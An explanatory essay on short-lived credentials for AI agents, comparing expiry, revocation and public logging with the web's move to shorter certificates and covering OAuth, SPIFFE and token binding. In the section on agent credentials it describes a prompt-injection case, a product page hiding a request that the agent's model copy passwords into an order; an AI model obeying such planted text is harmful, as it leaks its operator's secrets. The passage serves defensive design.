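# Short-lived credentials for AI agents, compared with revocation and public logging

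## What expiry, revocation and public logging each do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It may search a database, book a delivery or pay a bill, often on systems that other people run. Those systems refuse unknown callers, so the agent presents a credential, which is data that proves who it is or what it may do. A thief may copy a credential, or an administrator may grant one to the wrong program, and it will keep working until something stops it. Whoever issues a credential therefore has to decide how its authority will end.

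With expiry, the issuer writes an end time into the credential when creating it. With revocation, the issuer cancels the credential before that time. With public logging, the issuer enters the credential in a record open to anyone, so that outsiders can notice grants that should not exist. Designers of agent systems now rely heavily on expiry. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force, recommends short-lived credentials for agents and describes them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Expiry does seem to replace much of what revocation does, but it does not replace logging, because setting an end time does not make the credential's existence public.

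### A purchasing agent and its credentials

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that watches stock levels and orders spare parts through a supplier's website. Before shipping anything, the supplier needs one credential showing that the caller is the manufacturer's purchasing agent and another showing that the agent is authorized to spend the manufacturer's money.

Identity usually rests on a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. The holder keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove that the certificate belongs to it. The issuer is the service that creates and signs the certificate; for websites, this is a certificate authority (CA). The relying party is the service that checks the certificate and decides whether to accept it. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, and its identity document is called an SVID. SPIFFE's *Secure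 Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares an SVID to a passport. An SVID contains the program's name, a valid signature and, optionally, a public key, and is either a certificate in the format websites use or a signed token. Kasselman and colleagues class an agent as a running program, so the purchasing agent can use an ordinary SVID.

Permission usually comes through OAuth, a framework that lets a person authorize a program without giving it a password. With a single approval, called the standing grant, the head of purchasing allows the agent to place orders of up to €5,000 for the next ten days. Under this grant, the manufacturer's authorization server issues an access token that lasts perhaps an hour, and the agent attaches the token to each order. The supplier, which has agreed to accept these tokens, is the relying party. Long tasks can outlive an access token, as South (2025)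 points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, so the server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens without going back to the head of purchasing.

A refresh token does not extend the standing grant. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) gives an example in which the user grants ten days of access and the server requires an exchange at least every seven days. An exchange on day 2 gives the agent another seven days, but an exchange on day 7 gives it only three, because the grant ends on day 10. If the agent leaves its original refresh token unused for eight days, the server refuses it, although the grant has two days left. The purchasing agent is therefore subject to three time limits, and "a one-hour credential" describes only the shortest. The other two are seven days for using each refresh token and ten days for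 the grant.

None of these credentials guarantees how an agent will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stress in *AI Identity* that a valid SVID proves a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. For example, an agent with valid credentials can still order large quantities of the wrong bolt.

### When authority ends, and who can find out about it

Expiry ends a token's authority at a set time, even if nobody acts. The supplier compares the end time in the token with its own clock, which takes no network call and does not depend on anyone having noticed a problem. However, a statement in the token can become false before the token expires. SPIFFE's core specification warns operators that they cannot fully change a statement inside live SVIDs until every SVID carrying the old version has expired, and advises them to leave out anything volatile. If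 the head of purchasing cuts the agent's limit to €500 at noon, a token that states a limit of €5,000 and expires at 12:50 remains valid for another fifty minutes.

Revocation ends a credential's authority before it expires. It requires a decision to revoke and a channel that carries that decision to every relying party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists possible reasons to revoke an agent's credential: a leaked credential or abnormal calls, but also a cancelled workflow, a change of model or prompt, or poisoned memory. None of these events changes an expiry time that the issuer has already signed.

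*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lets a program send its own token to the authorization server, which invalidates it at once. This works when a program no longer needs its token, but a thief will not send the request. The server may also revoke tokens on its own initiative. Either way, there can be a propagation delay before the revocation reaches every server, and its length depends largely on the kind of token. Some tokens are references that the supplier must look up at the authorization server with every order, so revocation can take effect at the next order. Others are self-contained, and the supplier verifies the signature without contacting the authorization server. Revoking a self-contained token at once requires an extra channel between the two companies, which the 2013 standard left undefined.

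Lodderstedt and colleagues offer short-lived access tokens as the alternative in that case. The server stops honoring the refresh token, and the last access token expires within one token lifetime instead of being revoked. Their standard requires servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a company that cancels its agent's refresh token may well find that the agent can still buy parts until the hour is up.

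A public log affects who can find out that someone granted authority, but it does not end that authority. The established example is Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates and which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The log is append-only, meaning that its operator may add entries but not change or remove them. So that others can check this, the operator computes a hash of each entry (a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes), then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root remains, forming a Merkle tree. An inclusion proof consists of the few neighboring hashes that someone needs to recompute the root from one entry, at most three for a log of seven entries and about thirty for a log of a billion. A consistency proof shows in a similar way that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, unaltered.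 Monitors regularly fetch the new entries and look for names they are responsible for. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party.

A company's private audit log can also be tamper-evident, and Kasselman and colleagues require such logs for agent deployments. Their minimum record includes the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the action it requested, the decision, the time, and any revocation with its cause. Unlike Certificate Transparency logs, which are public, a private audit log is open only to the company and those it admits, so a supplier who suspects the company's own issuer can check the log only if the company allows it. The audit log also records each action, so four hundred orders produce four hundred entries. Certificate Transparency records that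 a certificate was issued, but not how it was later used.

Public logs of grants and audit logs of actions expose different failures. When a thief steals the purchasing agent's token, the public log contains only the expected entry, so exposing the theft requires a record of the agent's actions. When an issuer gives the agent's identity to an impostor, the impostor deals with the supplier directly, so the manufacturer's audit log of orders may be empty. A log of grants would contain an entry that nobody at the manufacturer can account for. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyzes systems of several cooperating agents, lists short-lived issuance, prompt revocation and tamper-evident audit as separate requirements, and its audit requirement concerns actions. Logging agents' grants publicly would be a new use of the Certificate Transparency design, though Laurie and colleagues note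 that the mechanism could log any form of binary data.

### One wrongly issued credential, from issue to last order

The times in this example are invented for illustration. At 09:00 a faulty rule at the manufacturer's authorization server gives a contractor's program a token in the purchasing agent's name. At 09:10 the program places its first false order. At 11:00 a clerk queries a delivery notice and the manufacturer discovers the mistake. Revocation, if the company has it, takes ten minutes to reach the supplier. If there is a public log, a monitor raises the alarm five minutes after the token is issued.

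| Controls in place | Mistake discovered | Supplier accepts orders until | Time open to false orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour token only | 11:00 | 09:00 next day | 23 h 50 min |
| 24-hour token, revocation | 11:00 | 11:10 | 2 h |
| One-hour token, no renewal | 11:00 | 10:00 | 50 min |
| One-hour token, renewal until discovery | 11:00 | 12:00 at the latest | up to 2 h 50 min |
| 24-hour token, public log | 09:05 | 09:00 next day | 23 h 50 min |
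| 24-hour token, public log, revocation | 09:05 | 09:15 | 5 min |
| One-hour token, public log, renewal until discovery | 09:05 | 10:00 | 50 min |

The credential exists for ten minutes before the impostor first misuses it. Only the log gives anyone a chance to discover the mistake in that time, because the entry is there from the start. Expiry helps if the impostor is slow, since a one-hour token still unused at 10:00 is worthless.

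Neither expiry nor revocation helps anyone discover misuse sooner. A short lifetime can make a late discovery matter less, as in the third row, where the token expires an hour before the clerk picks up the phone. The manufacturer still has to find and cancel fifty minutes of false orders, and to do so it needs records of actions, in this case the supplier's.

After misuse is discovered, revocation cuts the time until the last accepted order to the propagation delay. Expiry caps that time at one credential lifetime. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) measures this same period when it counts the unauthorized operations possible under expiry. The count starts at the decision to revoke, so it excludes misuse before discovery.

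The fourth row is a difficult case for expiry. The contractor's program has a standing grant, issued in error but valid, so it collects a fresh token every hour and keeps its authority even though each token expires on time. Expiry ends a credential if nobody acts, but to end a renewable grant before its own term runs out, somebody has to notice and stop the renewals. With a log, in the last row, somebody does this before the first renewal.

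A token's effects can continue after it stops working, because it may already have created another token or started a lasting job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that revoking the original then stops only that token. If one of the contractor's false orders was a monthly subscription, parts will keep arriving long after 12:00.

### Where the idea came from

The case for using expiry instead of revocation predates AI agents by decades. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest criticized the lists that issuers publish at intervals to name the certificates they have cancelled. He objected that the issuer decides how recent the evidence is, while the party relying on the certificate bears the risk of a wrong decision. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof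 of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly list cannot supply. Rivest argued that the simplest fresh evidence is a newly issued certificate, since someone the company has just fired cannot get one. He preferred certificates that are guaranteed valid until they expire to ordinary ones, which can be revoked earlier.

Later versions of Rivest's 1998 argument tend to leave out two points. First, Rivest wanted the relying party to set the freshness requirement, whereas the issuer chooses the lifetime of a modern short-lived credential. A supplier can still refuse any token more than ten minutes old if the token states its time of issue. Second, Rivest did not expect expiry to deal with stolen keys. For those he proposed separate bureaus that would collect signed notices of compromise and issue "certificates of health" for keys with no such notice against them. McDaniel and Rubin replied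 to his case against revocation lists in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"* (2001), and the lists stayed in use.

By 2012 revocation on the web was visibly failing. Browsers could consult a list or query the CA about a single certificate, but when the query got no answer, most of them accepted the certificate anyway. Rejecting it would have caused problems for users such as travelers on airport Wi-Fi, who have to load the payment page before any query can get out. But accepting it let an attacker who controlled the network defeat revocation by blocking the query. Blocking queries doesn't defeat expiry, because browsers warn users about an expired certificate without having to ask anyone. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, therefore proposed relying on expiry. A site would buy a year's service and receive a download address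 instead of a year-long certificate. Every day its server would check whether its certificate was close to expiry and, if so, fetch a new one valid for four days. To revoke, the CA would stop issuing new certificates. The year-long download address is in effect a standing grant, and the design is close to the one that agent platforms now use.

Topalovic and colleagues chose a four-day lifetime because browsers cached the answers to revocation queries for about that long on average, so the new scheme would react no more slowly than the old. That may not have been quick enough. They cite an earlier study in which more than 30% of revocations came within two days of issue, and a four-day certificate revoked that early would remain valid for at least two more days. They recommended combining short lifetimes with the list of revoked certificates that Google had begun to push to its Chrome browser.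 The list could block a fraudulent certificate in less than a day. It could also remove a CA that was no longer trustworthy, which the expiry of a website's certificate cannot do.

The web has since adopted a good part of this. Ristić reports in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that, as of 2026, certificates that last up to seven days carry no revocation information, and the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates is scheduled to fall to 47 days.

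## What the web's move to shorter certificates shows

The 47-day limit comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The Forum is a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers that writes the rules for website certificates. Browser makers enforce those rules by refusing to trust CAs that break them. The ballot lowers the maximum certificate lifetime in three steps. It also shortens the reuse period, during which a CA may keep issuing certificates based on one earlier check that the applicant controls the domain name.

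| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check | Oldest check behind a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column is the sum of the two periods. Under the old limits, a CA could check a name, wait 398 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 398 days, so a browser might rely on a check more than two years old. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) still had this schedule in its rules in September.

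Earlier attempts to shorten certificate lifetimes met more resistance. The first version of the rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, and the limit had fallen to 825 days by 2018. The security researcher Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, recalls that a further ballot failed in 2019 and that Apple imposed its own one-year cap in 2020. Rivest had wanted the relying party to set the freshness requirement, and Apple's cap came close to that because Apple makes the relying party's software. In 2025 the CAs voted 25 to 0 for the new schedule, with five abstentions. The four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) all supported it.

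Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the ballot, and much of its case rests on the idea that a certificate records what was true when it was issued. On that day, the CA has evidence that the applicant controls the name. If the applicant sells the domain a month later, the certificate will still name the seller's key. A shorter lifetime limits how long the certificate stays out of date, even if nobody reports the sale. Revocation depends on people acting, and the ballot's sponsors complain that CAs don't consistently revoke on time, even when the rules set a deadline for a known group of certificates, but they call the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

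The sponsors also expect shorter lifetimes to improve automation, which they list as a side benefit. A person can renew a certificate by hand once a year, but few will want to do it every six weeks. The rules have always required CAs to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, which implies that any website should be able to install a replacement within a day, but many sites have never been ready to do so. Sites that replace certificates routinely can also move faster when researchers break a cryptographic algorithm.

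Four of the five abstaining CAs gave reasons, which Helme collected. IdenTrust was unconvinced of the benefit for certificates that also vouch for an organization's identity, and Japan Registry Services was unsure that the timetable was realistic. SECOM and TWCA questioned the final limit of 47 days. SECOM had no answer for customers who might ask why 90 days was not short enough, and TWCA objected that nobody could show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carries. Helme replies that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days. This addresses the extra work the final reduction would create, but not TWCA's question about risk, and the ballot does not include an estimate of how much going from 100 days to 47 would reduce risk.

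### Why revocation failed on the web

Browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask CAs about individual certificates. Each query showed the CA which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) calls this a considerable privacy risk even when the CA discards the data, because the CA might keep some by accident or a government might compel it to. Mozilla's *CRLite* adds that the queries were usually unencrypted, so anyone along the network path could read them too. Waiting for the reply also delayed the start of a secure connection in Firefox by a median of 100 milliseconds.

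Visitors got little protection in return, because most browsers accepted the certificate if the revocation check got no reply. In 2012, Adam Langley compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash (Entrust, 2023). *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) described much the same situation a decade later. Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary website certificates for revocation, while Firefox and Safari did but often accepted a certificate when they got no reply. Command-line tools and the software libraries that programs use to call other services typically skipped the check by default. AI agents reach websites through such libraries, so an agent may be even less likely than a person with a browser to notice that a supplier's certificate has been revoked.

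Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that serves 762 million websites (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*), decided to stop answering OCSP queries altogether. At its peak in 2025, its OCSP service handled about 340 billion queries a month. To let existing certificates expire before the shutdown, Let's Encrypt planned to stop putting the service's address into new ones on 7 May 2025. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so by 6 August no valid certificate would contain the address. It switched off the servers that day, and Aas later reported "no major fallout". It now publishes revocations only as lists.

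Lists avoid the privacy problem but are bulky. The CAs that Firefox trusts publish about three thousand of them, totaling 300 megabytes, and no browser downloads that much every day. Google pushes a partial list to Chrome, and according to Mozilla, recent versions contain about 35,000 of the four million current revocations, or roughly 1%. Mozilla's own system, CRLite, compresses all four million into a 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days, with small updates in between, for an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox then checks each certificate on the user's own computer. Because it sends no query, the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and an attacker cannot block it. Mozilla includes every revocation because CAs give no reason for about half of them, which leaves no reliable way to pick out the dangerous ones.

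Helme still describes revocation as broken, which seems fair for software that skips the check but is out of date for Firefox on desktop computers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) requires a CA to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours, so a revocation should reach users in about a day and a half, plus the time Mozilla needs to process the lists. This is slow for an agent with a one-hour token, but far quicker than waiting for a 47-day certificate to expire.

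Shorter lifetimes make such lists more practical, because a revoked certificate can drop off the list when it expires. The length of the list is roughly the number of revocations per day multiplied by the average number of days the revoked certificates had left. At 20,000 revocations a day, the list would hold four million entries if the certificates had an average of 200 days left, and half a million if they had 25. Mozilla campaigned for shorter lifetimes partly for this reason.

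### Certificates that nobody has to revoke

The 2023 ballot that set the 24-hour rule also made OCSP optional and exempted very short certificates from revocation. CAs approved it by 28 votes to 1 and browser makers by 3 to 0. The exemption originally covered certificates that last up to ten days. The limit is seven days for certificates issued since 15 March 2026. An exempt certificate doesn't need to contain the address of a revocation list or status service. The CA may revoke it but doesn't have to, even if someone steals the key.

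The Forum chose ten days to match the rules for revocation evidence. A CA could already issue a list or an OCSP reply that stayed valid for that long, so a browser holding an old reply might accept a revoked certificate for up to ten days. A ten-day certificate with no revocation leaves the browser exposed for no longer than that. Topalovic and colleagues had made a similar argument, but used the average age of saved replies instead of the maximum. Where revocation works well, expiry alone can protect users less quickly. A Firefox user might be safe from a revoked certificate within a day and a half, but a thief who steals the key of a new seven-day certificate can use it for nearly a week if the CA does not revoke the certificate.

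Let's Encrypt began offering short-lived certificates to everyone in January 2026. According to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, they last 160 hours, website operators have to request them, and there is no plan to make them the default. The exception is certificates for numerical internet addresses, which must be short-lived because these addresses change hands more often than domain names do. Basing a credential's lifetime on how quickly the certified fact can become false is a sensible rule for agents too.

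Most websites have not taken up the offer. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still had the default lifetime of 90 days. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, thirteen months before the Forum's limit reaches 47 days. On the same two dates, Let's Encrypt will also cut how long it reuses domain checks, from 30 days to 10 days and then to seven hours.

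Caution about shorter certificates is understandable, because they leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, compares a 90-day certificate renewed after 60 days with a six-day certificate renewed after about four. If the operator's software tries once a day, it gets some thirty attempts before the 90-day certificate expires but only about three with the six-day one, so somebody has to be available at weekends. Even smaller reductions will cause problems for some operators. Helme expects that many sites renew on a fixed 60-day schedule. With a 64-day certificate, they will renew four days before it expires, but with a 45-day certificate, they would show visitors an expired certificate for the last fifteen days of every cycle.

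### How much exposure a shorter lifetime removes

Ma and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how much shorter lifetimes help. They looked for stale certificates, which are still valid although the facts behind them have changed. They focused on cases that leave an outsider with a working key for someone else's website. When a domain changes owners, for example, the previous owner keeps the key. A fraudster could buy a domain, get a 13-month certificate, return the domain for a full refund, and wait for someone else to buy it. This also happens without bad intent when a website leaves a hosting company that managed its certificate, because the company still has the key. The researchers also counted keys that their owners had reported as compromised.

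They started from five billion certificates in the Certificate Transparency logs. They compared these with registration records for .com and .net from 2016 to 2021 to find domains that had changed hands. They also checked the internet's address records daily for three months in 2022 to find websites that had left the hosting company Cloudflare, and downloaded the CAs' revocation lists daily for six months to find compromised keys. They found 7.7 million stale certificates for domains that had changed hands, 854,000 for websites that had left Cloudflare, and 286,000 with compromised keys.

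They then simulated shorter certificate lifetimes. For each certificate that had lasted longer than 90 days, they set the expiry date to day 90 and counted how many days of exposure this removed. They did the same for limits of 215 and 45 days.

| Cause of exposure | Days removed by a 215-day limit | By a 90-day limit | By a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain changed hands | 35.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
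| Website left Cloudflare | 45.3% | 75.3% | 97.7% |
| Key compromised | 44.3% | 75.2% | 89.6% |

These figures are a partial answer to SECOM and TWCA. For compromised keys, about a quarter of the exposure remains at 90 days and about a tenth at 45, so the second cut removes more than half of what the first leaves. For the other two causes, it removes at least three quarters. However, TWCA asked about risk, and exposure is only part of that. The researchers had no data on whether anyone had misused a stale certificate. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands, they found that about 1% had shown malicious activity while the previous owner still held a valid certificate. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, since the paper's introduction gives a lower range of 29 to 67% for the 90-day limit.

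Shorter lifetimes did much less to reduce the number of compromised certificates. About half of the ownership changes and departures from Cloudflare came more than 90 days after issue, so with a 90-day limit those certificates would already have expired. Only 1% of the key compromises came that late, so a 90-day limit would have left nearly all of the stolen keys usable, but for a much shorter time. A single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy accounted for more than 65% of the compromise reports and may distort this result.

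Reported compromises also include only those that somebody noticed. The security company GitGuardian had found about a million private keys that programmers had accidentally published since 2021, and it worked with Google to check which of them belonged to certificates (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers calculated the public key for each private key and searched for its hash in the Certificate Transparency logs. They matched more than 40,000 keys to 140,000 certificates, of which 2,600 were still valid in September 2025. Most of the others had presumably expired. An owner who doesn't know that a key has leaked has no reason to ask for revocation, so only expiry stops the key from working.

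Ma and colleagues calculated all of their savings on the assumption that nobody renews the stale certificate, and they warn that automation can break that assumption. An owner who plans to sell a domain would probably stop renewing by hand, but unattended software may fetch one more certificate just before the sale. The previous owner may even be able to renew after the sale if the CA still relies on an old check of the domain. In 2023 a CA could rely on such a check for up to 398 days, which is why the Forum had to shorten the reuse period as well as the lifetime. The same weakness allowed the contractor's program to collect a fresh token every hour under a mistaken standing grant.

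### How far the comparison with agents holds

A website certificate identifies the holder of a key, for most websites only by domain name, and grants no authority to act. The applicant typically proves control of the name by placing a random value chosen by the CA in the domain's address records or on a web page. The purchasing agent's nearest equivalent is the SVID that identifies it. The access token that lets the agent spend €5,000 has no equivalent in a website certificate. A supplier may keep the same domain name for twenty years, whereas the head of purchasing can change a spending limit within an hour. The web's experience therefore provides little evidence about how long a permission should last.

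The Forum's rules apply to certificates for servers that are reachable over the internet. They do not cover callers or the internal CAs that companies run for their own programs. Let's Encrypt has been removing the setting that allowed its certificates to identify the party making a connection, with an end date of May 2026. The manufacturer will therefore need its own issuer for the agent's identity, and it can choose any certificate lifetime.

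A 47-day lifetime would be a poor choice for an agent's credentials. If a thief could use them to place one false order a minute, a 47-day lifetime would allow 67,680 orders, a 160-hour lifetime 9,600, and a one-hour lifetime 60. A stolen agent token is also more immediately useful than a stolen website key. To impersonate the website, the thief has to get between visitors and the real server, for example by tampering with the network. A copied access token may work from anywhere, unless the issuer has tied it to a key that the thief lacks.

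Some of the web's reasons for giving up on revocation are weaker for agents. A CA has to reach billions of browsers it knows nothing about, but the manufacturer's agent may deal with a few dozen suppliers under contract. A supplier that asks the manufacturer's authorization server whether a token is still good reveals only that the manufacturer's agent is placing an order, which the manufacturer is entitled to know. The supplier can also refuse an order when no answer comes, because a delayed order is only a nuisance, whereas a browser that refused to connect could lock its user out of airport Wi-Fi. Revocation could well work better for agents than it did for websites, at least where the parties know each other and someone is willing to run the service.

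The web kept public logging as certificate lifetimes got shorter. The exemption for seven-day certificates covers only revocation, and Chrome and Safari still require those certificates to be logged. More frequent renewal means more log entries, and Feisty Duck reported that logs were already under strain before lifetimes were cut. But if a CA issues a six-day certificate to an impostor, the certificate's expiry will not alert anyone to the mistake. Other safeguards also depend on the logs. Mozilla uses them to build CRLite, and GitGuardian needed them to find out whose keys had leaked.

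Logs are less helpful with certificates that become stale. As Ma and colleagues point out, the CA issued those certificates correctly, so a monitor looking for mistakes at issuance would find nothing wrong. Someone who buys a second-hand domain can still search the logs for its unexpired certificates, then ask the CA to revoke them or wait for them to expire.

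## Issuing and renewing an agent's credentials

The manufacturer has to run its own issuer, and the closest thing to an agreed procedure for this is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, known as AIMS after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. AIMS explains how to combine SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards, and introduces no new protocol. In July 2026 its editors asked the WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which works on identities for running programs, to adopt it. The minutes record several statements of support and one objection, that the draft conflates definitions. Another participant doubted that every agent is a "workload", the group's word for a running program. The group had adopted AIMS by September, but it is still a draft, and the rules in its July text may change.

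### From a running program to an access token

Before issuing a credential, the manufacturer's platform must identify the program requesting it. The platform does this by inspecting the program from outside, because a password would have to be stored where the program could read it, and a thief might read it there too. SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, runs a helper process on each machine. When a program requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to determine the calling process, its user account and its software image. If these match the entry an administrator wrote in advance for `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing-agent`, the program receives an SVID with that name.

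Kasselman and colleagues call this inspection posture assessment and leave its form to each company. One signal may be enough where little is at stake, while a riskier deployment might also need evidence from the hardware or a record of where the software came from. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential and how long that credential lasts. All of this is easier for a company that builds and runs its own agents. Yaron Sheffer points out in a review of the draft that a company renting an agent from a vendor may have little ability to inspect it or control its identity (review quoted in full in Bu, 2026).

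If the SVID is a certificate, SPIFFE supplies a new key pair with it. Some signed tokens also identify a key, but a JWT-SVID is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it. Kasselman and colleagues require every credential to have an expiry time but only recommend a short lifetime, so a one-year certificate could comply if there were a good reason for it. They reject static API keys, the fixed passwords that many programs still use, because they don't identify the caller, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

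The language model inside the agent must not have access to any of these credentials. The model reads outside text that may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier's product page might include a hidden request to copy all passwords into the comment field of the next order. A model without access to the passwords cannot copy them. Sheffer asked for this rule in June, and the July text includes it. Bu suggests putting the keys in a separate component, which receives a limited request from the model and can reject it. For example, the model would request 400 bolts from a particular supplier, and the component would check the request and attach the token. This protects the token, but a misled model can still request the wrong bolts, and the component will pass on any order within its limits.

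Next, the agent needs permission to buy. The head of purchasing signs in to the manufacturer's authorization server through a browser and approves the request. The server sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. During this exchange, the agent proves its identity with its SVID, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the agent's credential. An agent that acts on its own behalf skips the approval and the code and authenticates with its SVID. In both cases, the SVID replaces the "client secret", a long-lived password that OAuth programs have traditionally used.

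The access token should be narrow. It names the agent, the head of purchasing as the person the agent acts for, the supplier as the only intended recipient, and the permitted actions. If the supplier trusted only its own authorization server, the agent would first exchange its token at the manufacturer's server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server, and then exchange that grant for an access token there.

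Sheffer suggests that an SVID alone should be enough when one program calls another in the same company and neither acts for anyone else. The receiving program would verify the caller's name and decide for itself what to allow. Sheffer faults the draft for lacking guidance on when developers can leave out OAuth.

### The fields of one token

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft that adapts AIMS to platforms hosting many agents for each customer, gives a complete example of a signed grant. On such platforms, the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials with outside services, so companies tend to share one credential among all their agents. The outside service then can't tell which agent did what. Carleton proposes that the customer's administrator configure the service once to trust the platform's issuer for that customer.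 The platform then signs a grant whenever an agent needs access, and the service accepts agents it has never seen before.

The example is for a customer called Acme. The main fields are as follows, with the web prefixes left off.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `acme.agents.platform.example` | The issuer, which serves only Acme |
| `sub` | `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e` | The agent |
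| `aud` | `as.saas.example` and its token address | The authorization server that may accept the grant |
| `iat` | `1785271680` | Time of issue: 28 July 2026, 20:48:00 UTC |
| `exp` | `1785271980` | Time of expiry: 20:53:00 UTC |
| `jti` | `7d0f5a2b-93c8-4f0e-9c33-1b6a0e6d5f10` | A unique number for this grant |
| `name` | `Support Triage Agent` | A label for people to read, which may change |
| `roles` | `responder` | A property that the service translates into permissions |

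The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and the difference between them is the lifetime, 300 seconds. The agent's identifier is deliberately meaningless, and the platform must never give it to another agent, because the new agent might inherit permissions that the service had assigned to the old one.

The agent exchanges this grant for an access token. Carleton forbids the server to issue a refresh token, so the agent has to return with a newly signed grant whenever its access token expires. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing grants for it. The agent could still exchange its last grant just before that grant expires, so its access can continue for up to one grant lifetime plus one access token lifetime. With a five-minute grant and a one-hour access token, the maximum is 65 minutes.

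In late 2025, SPIRE's signed tokens also lasted five minutes by default, while its certificates lasted an hour. Access tokens from the large cloud providers lasted about an hour by default. Amazon's token service defaulted to one hour when a program took on a role, with a minimum of fifteen minutes. Google Cloud's default was also one hour. Microsoft's was a random time between 60 and 90 minutes, which administrators could reduce to ten minutes. Under the November 2025 authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, access tokens should be short-lived, but the rules did not set a specific lifetime.

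### Passing an order along inside the supplier

Several of the supplier's programs may handle an order. One might check the stock, another might book a delivery van, and a third might charge the manufacturer's account. If each program passes the access token to the next, a copy may end up in a log file or a crash report. Anyone who finds the copy before the token expires could use it to place a different order.

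Kasselman and colleagues therefore advise the supplier to exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only inside the supplier's systems and only for this order. The service that issues the transaction token adds details such as the amount, the caller's network address and a unique transaction number. Nobody can use a token for €420 of bolts to order €4,200 worth, or to place a second order. According to the IETF minutes, one of the draft's editors sees this as a general pattern, with OAuth used between organizations and WIMSE's tokens within them.

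The arrangement is more complicated when the supplier has to call another company. If its delivery program books a courier, the draft allows that program to exchange its transaction token for a new access token that the courier will accept. Sheffer objects that transaction tokens have no standard field for the scope of a permission, so it is unclear how the limits on the original token carry over to the new one. The July text still allows the exchange without resolving this. Until the editors do, the server issuing the new token needs its own rule for what a €420 order of bolts allows the delivery program to request from a courier.

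### Making a stolen copy fail

Expiry only limits how long a thief can use a copied bearer token. Tying the token to a key can make the copy useless from the start, as long as the thief can't also use the key.

NIST, the US standards agency, traces many security incidents to the loss and misuse of static and long-lived tokens. In September, it finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). For agents, it highlights Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth. With DPoP, the agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for an access token. The authorization server puts a hash of that key into the token. For every order, the agent signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the address the agent is calling, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The supplier checks that the key that verifies the signature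 matches the hash in the token, and that the proof is recent and intended for this request. A thief who has copied the token from a log file cannot produce a new proof without the private key, so the supplier refuses the order.

WIMSE has a similar mechanism for identity tokens. In an older approach, mutual TLS, the agent and the supplier both present certificates when they open a connection. The authorization server can tie an access token to the agent's certificate, so that the token works only over connections opened with that certificate. This fails if a proxy ends the connection and opens a new one to the supplier, as happens in many company networks. Signed proofs still work through such a proxy, but an eavesdropper might replay one because they are not tied to a connection. Kasselman and colleagues list the usual remedies, which include short lifetimes for the proofs, unique numbers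 that the supplier accepts only once, and a named recipient.

Frequent renewal can interfere with the protection that comes from tying an access token to an agent's certificate. SPIFFE issues a new key with each SVID. If the agent replaces its certificate every thirty minutes but its access token lasts an hour, the token will be tied to a certificate the agent has stopped using. The agent then has to request a new access token each time its certificate changes, or keep the old certificate until the token expires. Using a separate key for DPoP avoids the problem.

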